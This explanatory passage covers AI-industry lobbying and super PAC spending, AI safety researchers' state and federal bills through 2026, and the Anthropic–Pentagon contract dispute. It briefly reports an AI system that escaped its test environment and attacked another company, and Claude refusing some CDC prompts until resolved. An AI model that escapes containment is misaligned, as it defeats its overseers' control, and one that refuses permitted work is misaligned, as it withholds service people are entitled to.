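Lobbying means direct attempts to influence legislation or officials, and US law requires companies to disclose it above set thresholds. OpenAI registered its own lobbyists effective October 2023, less than five months after Altman's testimony. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety, registered in March 2024, according to its *Lobbying Registration*.

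The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 totals for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and those for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Raw Story. Anthropic's 2025 total is the sum of the quarterly filings collected by LegiList. For 2024, OpenAI's figure is the sum of the filings listed by Ithildin. The 2024 figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were calculated from the growth rates in the reports used for their 2025 totals, and those for Meta and Anthropic come from press tallies published at the time.

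| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.4 | 26.3 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| Microsoft | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The newer companies initially spent little on lobbying. OpenAI reported $260,000 for the last quarter of 2023. In the second quarter of 2026 it reported $1.2 million and Anthropic $1.97 million, and Quartz (2026) noted that Anthropic had already passed its 2025 total. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

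Published totals for lobbying spending differ. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, for example, while the company's own filing shows $840,000. This is probably partly because some totals add the reports of outside lobbying firms. Under the law, a company's own report should already include what it pays such firms, so adding the two can count the same money twice. The disclosures also cover only the most direct part of a policy team's work, leaving out activities such as published research and policy advertising.

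In 2019 OpenAI's policy staff mostly wrote papers. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that by early 2026 AI companies were expanding their Washington offices and hiring more outside firms. In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company knows a good deal about these subjects but also has a financial interest in them, since export controls hold back Chinese competitors. Peter Denning's rule that the ACM should speak where it had expertise also left room for self-interest, as when the society asked for a computer network.

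### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found in federal filings that the group's network had received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders.

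Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's 2015 announcement, which promised value for everyone. In 2025 he and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and he told *Wired* that his political giving served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. He may well believe that light regulation is best for everyone. But he also owns a large stake in the company, and his claim to serve humanity does not help voters judge whether he is right.

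Public First Action, the main opposing group, wants safety rules and government oversight of AI. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. "We don't want to sit on the sidelines," Anthropic (2026) wrote, adding that the policies it favoured "aren't partisan" and would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. In July it gave another $20 million, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

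Whether Anthropic was paying for elections is less clear than the headlines suggested. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate, a limit it had not mentioned in February. The sums are consistent with that limit. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), with only $20 million coming from Anthropic. The filings Koltai examined show that Public First Action passed about $24 million to its three super PACs, and it could have drawn all of that from other donors' money.

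However, a gift restricted to public education frees a group to spend its other money on campaigns. Public First Action is also a "social welfare" non-profit, which does not have to name its donors or list its spending, so outsiders cannot check much of this. That legal form is an awkward choice for a group that demands transparency from AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation which found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog has alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

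Both networks claim to work with both parties, and each funds a separate group for each side. Leading the Future has sent about $20 million each to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans. Public First Action funds Jobs and Democracy for Democratic candidates and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober, in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs ran advertisements that supported or criticized Trump, depending on the audience. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI.

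Anthropic called Public First Action "bipartisan" in February and "nonpartisan" in July, but a group can work with both parties and still take sides. Each network's aims could pass as nonpartisan, since it has a consistent position on AI and would support a candidate of either party who shared it, but its campaigning could not, because it takes a side in every race and appeals to party loyalty. A voter who watched the McAdams advertisement would learn which party to be angry with, but not what its funders wanted McAdams to do in Congress.

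### The elections of November 2026

The AI super PACs' most expensive race was the Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not keep a supporter of AI regulation from winning the primary. Bores said afterwards that the spending had served "to elevate the issue of AI".

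Both networks then became more cautious. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how much voters disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. The caution also makes the networks' record harder to judge, because a super PAC can claim credit for candidates who were sure to win.

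*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much a super PAC's win rate depends on how competitive its races were. Its example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. They had won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

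Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, by Stan's figures, though *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put the AI money at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, Laurie Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, also lost. The Guardrails Alliance, which says it represents workers and activists, had spent $612,000 against her.

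Public First did better, but its results were mixed. It had spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel. It had also spent $960,000 supporting the Republican Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, but he lost the general election. Public First still called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. A national swing to the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, explains much of the result, though the headline of Chow (2026), *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits a backlash against AI. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, which would be odd if voters had been choosing between the networks' positions on AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the newsletter *Transformer*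 judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The ballot measures are better evidence of opinion because voters faced the question directly, and they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41. Altman had concluded in October, before the elections, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Whether the money bought influence

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. But the study treats the donors as one industry buying the policies it wants, although Leading the Future and Public First want opposite policies and spent more than $21 million fighting each other in New York. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action,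 made a similar mistake when he told POGO's reporter that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since Public First, which supports regulation, had raised $80 million by then.

The industry's clearest defeat came in Congress, before either network existed. In the summer of 2025 large technology companies and investors supported a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The editor of *Transformer* wrote that AI safety advocates kept losing every major policy fight. He admitted in *Who really won the moratorium fight?* that within a day Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had abandoned a deal on the moratorium and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Leading the Future began the next month, so its founders may have concluded that lobbying was not enough. Public First later supported Blackburn's campaign for governor.

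The industry did much better with the president. In December 2025 Trump signed an order limiting state regulation of AI. Michael Beckel of the campaign-finance group Issue One told Raw Story that the order was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". That is a fair description, but the industry's money is not the only possible cause. Trump had opposed most regulation of AI since his first days back in office, and some of his advisers came from the same venture capital circles as the donors. Agreement with Trump may have led to the donors' payments and access as much as it resulted from them.

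Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* argues that lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. It found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025. That count reflects wide interest in AI, but it doesn't establish that lobbying blocked regulation. Hospitals, unions and film studios employ lobbyists too, and many of them want more rules. Congress also fails to pass laws on many subjects that attract no lobbyists.

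Anthropic's record suggests another reason for caution about these totals. Its lobbying spending more than quadrupled in a year, to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had poor relations with the White House (Fortune, 2026). Its dispute with the Pentagon also became public that quarter. Companies often hire more lobbyists because they are losing, so high spending can be a sign of weak influence.

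Election results may also miss the influence Fairshake sought, which was to make legislators afraid to oppose it. They don't show when a member of Congress drops a bill to avoid a hostile campaign. Bores's defeat could have frightened legislators in this way, although Lasher's success with a similar platform in the same race should have reassured anyone watching closely. After the November losses, legislators have less to fear from Leading the Future, and *Transformer* judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

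The strongest evidence for OpenAI's influence is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate power, reports that OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House. The order lets companies voluntarily give the government their models for a cybersecurity evaluation of up to 30 days before release. Three years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could refuse a licence.

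## AI safety researchers and legislation

Companies such as OpenAI hired lobbyists because new laws could cost them money. AI safety researchers work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. They had a more serious reason to care about laws, since many of them thought the technology might kill everyone, but until about 2022 most of them asked governments for very little.

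### The early norm against politics

Part of the reluctance goes back to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published on 18 February 2007. He argued that humans evolved in small groups where being on the wrong side of a political dispute could get a person killed, so they still treat political debate as combat. "Arguments are soldiers," he wrote, meaning that people who have chosen a side feel they must support every argument for it and attack every argument against it.

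One of Yudkowsky's examples was a standard puzzle from AI research on automated reasoning: if Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, is Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky thought the example distracted students and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field.

In his 2007 essay "Politics Is the Mind-Killer," Eliezer Yudkowsky advised writers to leave out needless political jabs and take their examples from the distant past, but he said he was not asking anyone to be apolitical. The title still became a slogan on LessWrong, the forum he founded two years later, where many future AI safety researchers met and where members discouraged talk of current politics. One early reader found this odd, because members also discussed how a superintelligent machine should treat humanity. Such a machine would probably reduce the income and status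 of every politician alive, and any plan to give it humanity's values would need a way to weigh one person's values against another's, as voting systems do.

Many researchers also stayed out of legislation because they thought the problem was mainly technical. When thousands of them signed an open letter on AI safety in January 2015, they asked for more research, not laws. Many preferred to advise officials and laboratories privately, because they had watched climate change become a partisan issue in the United States and feared the same for AI. They also disagreed on what to ask for. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, saw no consensus even on whether hastening AI would be good or bad. By 2023 he had a list of policies that he tentatively thought would help.

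### Public warnings in 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, challenged the reluctance in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She observed that people who feared a dangerous machine had mostly tried to build a safe one first. She thought that trying to stop anyone from building the dangerous one was "basic and obvious" enough to deserve at least some consideration. She also disputed the view that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, listing cases in which people had done so. American regulators kept strep A vaccines out of human trials for about thirty years, and geneticists organized their own moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s.

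Her examples show that societies can slow a technology, but most of them concern research that brought its sponsors much less money than AI does. One reader ranked her essay among the most important of 2022 but worried that slowing AI would require allies who cared about other things, such as jobs or copyright, and that people in an alliance tend to adopt its beliefs. Yudkowsky had earlier expressed the same fear in more general terms.

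On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but no laboratory paused. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose paper on language models the letter cited, objected that it focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

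Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing an illegal data centre. He had warned in an earlier essay that politics damages people's thinking, yet this was about the most political demand anyone in the field had made. He could reply that the essay had never told people to keep quiet about a real danger.

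On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, the organizers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The sentence proposed no policy, so executives could sign it and later oppose any particular law.

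Hinton had left Google that month. He had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. The *New York Times* implied that he had left in order to criticise the company. He corrected this on Twitter, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly. In the 1980s he had left an American university for Canada partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. In 2023 he openly took a position on AI, but he gave up a conflict of interest so that people could judge his warning without wondering who paid him. Miles Brundage did the same at OpenAI the following year.

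### California's SB 1047

The researchers' first big test in a legislature came in February 2024, when the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode, a youth group that Sneha Revanur had founded at fifteen.

In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Developers also had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill required annual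 independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, allowed the state's attorney general to sue, and protected whistleblowers.

In August, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders, calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep learning team, also opposed it.

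Li argued that the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models, and that the shutdown rule would discourage companies from publishing models that academics depend on. Her first objection was substantial, but the second was weaker by late August, because the amended rule covered only copies that the developer still controlled. Ng made the tool argument almost in its pure form, writing that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that lawmakers should regulate those applications, not the motor. LeCun agreed that regulators should not regulate research and development.

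Ng's analogy works for most uses of a language model but less well for the harms the bill named. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen has that dangerous ability before its developer releases it, and the developer is best placed to test for it. Defenders of the bill could also point out that courts already expect manufacturers to take reasonable care over foreseeable misuse.

Both sides claimed scientific authority, but computer scientists could settle few of their disagreements. Whether the number of operations used in training is a good guide to a model's danger is a technical question, but deciding whether a small chance of catastrophe justifies a burden on open research takes the kind of judgement that Richard Rudner said no amount of evidence can make. Hinton had good reasons, from his knowledge of neural networks, to think that nobody understood them well enough, but he could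 not work out from that knowledge how California should write a liability rule. Opponents had the same difficulty, since nobody had measured how many start-ups or open models the bill would prevent.

People also looked for financial motives. Li had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. Critics said Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, stood to profit from the bill because he had co-founded a firm that tested AI systems. He gave up his shares in July.

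OpenAI's Jason Kwon opposed the bill in an August letter, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, answered that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and reminded legislators that Altman had asked the Senate for regulation. Anthropic first asked for changes, including fewer powers for the state to act before harm had occurred. After legislators accepted many of them, it wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies asked the governor to sign the bill.

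Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, which could give the public a false sense of security about small models used in risky settings. This technical objection was partly fair, but the size threshold also spared small companies. Newsom had earlier said he was worried about a chilling effect on the state's industry, so the objection was probably not his only reason for the veto.

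### Weaker laws that passed

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise him on what to do next. Their recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must now publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and assess the risks of models they use only internally, a duty Encode negotiated for. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but SB 53 has no audits, no shutdown rule and no duty of reasonable care.

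New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote with Andrew Gounardes, was similarly softened. The version that passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, though it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee them.

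Revanur thinks that SB 1047 had to fail for SB 53 to succeed, because the fight over the first bill educated legislators and prompted Newsom to convene a group of experts. She has an interest in this interpretation, but the fight did lead to the expert group. She concedes that many companies already wrote safety plans voluntarily, but says the laws matter more for giving states practice in regulating AI. Illinois has since passed a law requiring the third-party audits that California left out, which is some evidence for her view.

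The experts who quietly advised the governor may have achieved more than the famous scientists who signed letters. But the governor would not have asked for advice without the letters and the bill, and the advice led to a much weaker law than Hinton and Bengio had wanted.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were having dinner at home. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief in support of blocking it. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits in all.

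Kwon said the company had reason to ask who was funding a group that had taken Musk's side in court. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Asking about funding was legitimate in such a case, but messages to legislators about a safety bill had little to do with funding. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI executive, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The subpoenas gave Encode more publicity than it had ever had. Revanur criticised the subpoenas in measured terms because she expected to face OpenAI's lobbyists in every state for years and wanted them to see her as an honest opponent.

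### Researchers or advocates

By then some people thought the field had put its effort in the wrong place. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for strict safety laws, estimated in 2025 that three researchers worked on American AI governance for every advocate, and called the ratio backwards. In his view, AI companies' bad incentives were already well understood. The companies would profit from releasing early while everyone else bore most of the risk, and he thought only political effort could change that.

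He also rejected the old excuse that nobody knew what to ask for. He argued that a law with a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion, even at a modest $1 million per life. He estimated that complying with strict rules would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1 percent is an assumption, and his opponents disputed whether a given law would reduce the risk at all.

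His estimate of the ratio came from an advocate who was raising money. The same year, the center told supporters that it would have to close within 30 days without new donations. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years, and said that three offices had accepted its edits to three bills, none of which passed. It would not name the offices because that would break Washington conventions, so donors could not check the claim.

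Some funders had heard from third parties that the center was a poor investment, and the center itself admitted that its reputation had suffered. Its critics thought it was also hurting the whole field, because officials who met one pushy lobbyist might trust the next researcher less. Surveys and experiments have tested parts of this idea on scientists in general. Green-Lowe could reply that officials' trust doesn't help researchers who never ask for anything.

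Later events suggest that he was right about timing and too pessimistic about what was possible. In 2025 he said that congressional staff responded to the idea of banning superintelligence research with blank stares, and guessed that only protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War would make a moratorium a serious proposal. In September 2026, without any such protests, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban the research, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Accidents and public alarm had probably done more to bring this about than researchers or lobbyists.

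Revanur believes in advocacy but sees the same danger that Yudkowsky does. She said in May 2026 that people are rewarded for perfecting a message in politics and for doubting it in safety research. Practising one habit tends to weaken the other, and she warns newcomers that they may become skilled at delivering a message they never questioned.

### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she had agreed because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have suspended those laws for three years and that at least one safety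 group said it did too little about advanced AI.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* was more favorable. Under the draft, licensed auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas the Illinois law covers only whether a company follows its own plan. But the government could not force a company to take the auditors' advice.

The two representatives introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards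 and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation.

On 28 July employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous on the first day, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

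The employees asked only for the ability to slow down, but that was close to what Grace had asked her colleagues to consider. Their statement also directly affected legislation. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill to have federal evaluators track how far companies' AI systems do AI research by themselves. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, presents the bill as a response to the statement and cites an AI system that had escaped its test environment the month before and attacked another company.

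In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, partly because, Coxon said, AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that Senate negotiators were discussing requiring companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions, which resembled the central duty of SB 1047. But Ted Cruz, the Republican in the talks, described the aim as addressing biological and nuclear threats, which left out the loss of control over AI that Coxon and many safety researchers feared most.

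On 16 September twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. Malo Bourgon signed for MIRI, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Kokotajlo also signed, as did Alexander Turner, who had left Google DeepMind. By the end of the month the Senate talks had stalled, and Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

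Anthropic then damaged its standing with its natural allies. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company had promised to revise the draft.

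By early December there were three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model, much as Altman had proposed in 2023. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It could in effect ban fully automated AI research, though most of its rules would take 18 months to come into force.

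Congress had passed none of these bills by then, so the researchers' influence shows mainly in the text of proposals. Trahan had no Republican partner on her new version, though she was still talking to Obernolte. He had wanted to override state laws from the start, so she may have lost his support by dropping that provision.

### Staying nonpartisan

Safety groups stay nonpartisan partly because the law requires it. An American charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts may not support or oppose candidates, and under the usual formula a charity that spends $1 million a year may spend only $175,000 of it on lobbying. A "social welfare" non-profit can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction, and many foundations find such groups hard to fund. Only about 40 percent of the Center for AI Policy's work would have qualified for charitable money. These rules probably explain some of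 Green-Lowe's ratio, because research is much easier to fund than lobbying.

The groups also look for sponsors in both parties and arguments that suit each. The progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both signed ARI's September letter. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring large developers to be able to shut their systems down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told supporters of the industry that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" in a statement from Lieu's office about the proposal.

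Opponents have attacked this neutrality by alleging "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. In October 2023 Ng said that large technology companies were exaggerating the risk of extinction to obtain such rules. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of the same thing. Hinton answered that his own case did not fit the theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about that risk. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Amodei replied that the company had supported many of the administration's policies, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

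The charge is somewhat plausible for companies, since Altman proposed licensing and a leaked Anthropic draft was lenient toward Anthropic. It is much less plausible for the independent groups, which were among the angriest critics of that draft.

The other charge is that the groups belong to the left. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project had hired lobbyists in the Republican states of Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah to promote laws on safety plans. In Nebraska they spent nearly $50,000 in about ten weeks. Encode had received money from foundations linked to the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar, and Revanur had interned for a Democratic congresswoman. A former Open Philanthropy official runs the Secure AI Project, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also gives heavily to Democrats.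 Both groups replied that they work with politicians of both parties.

A group's staff histories and donors are reasons to look closely, but whether it is nonpartisan depends on what it does. Encode has promoted both the Democrat Pete Buttigieg and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, and in January 2026 it gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. Days later, Fiefia introduced a bill that Encode supported. That looks more like ordinary lobbying than covert help for Democrats, though voters may dislike it just as much. The *Examiner* had a better point when it noted that Encode had published, and later removed, criticism of the federal immigration agency. Taking sides on immigration makes it harder for a group to win Republicans' trust on AI.

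The strongest evidence for the charge, which the *Examiner* did not use, is that Democrats control the legislatures of the three states that passed the toughest laws, California, New York and Illinois. But the Trump administration has worked against similar bills in Republican states, so the pattern may reflect its opposition more than the groups' politics. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, defends the bill partly on conservative grounds, saying in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Rep. Jacobs's office, that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

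## The 2026 dispute over Pentagon contracts

While safety researchers were asking legislators for limits on AI, Anthropic was trying to keep two limits in its contracts with the Pentagon. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets a government customer use an AI model for any purpose the law permits. The order came in a section of his AI strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

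Pentagon officials thought that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use their tools. They also feared that a model might refuse a task during an operation. A somewhat similar problem had occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until the company and its partners resolved the issue. But those refusals came from safeguards in the commercial product, and a clause about lawful use does not by itself remove such safeguards.

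### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret projects, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not have enforced these limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered.

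In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent the winter exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei defended the weapons exception mainly with the argument from technical expertise. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might "prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them. On this argument, most of his objection would lapse once the models were reliable enough, though he also wanted proper oversight.

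The surveillance exception was openly political. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". In January he had assured Michael that both proposed exceptions came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. That described the weapons exception fairly but fitted surveillance less well. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but Amodei worried more that AI would be very good at surveillance.

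### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that his concerns were "understandable". He said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

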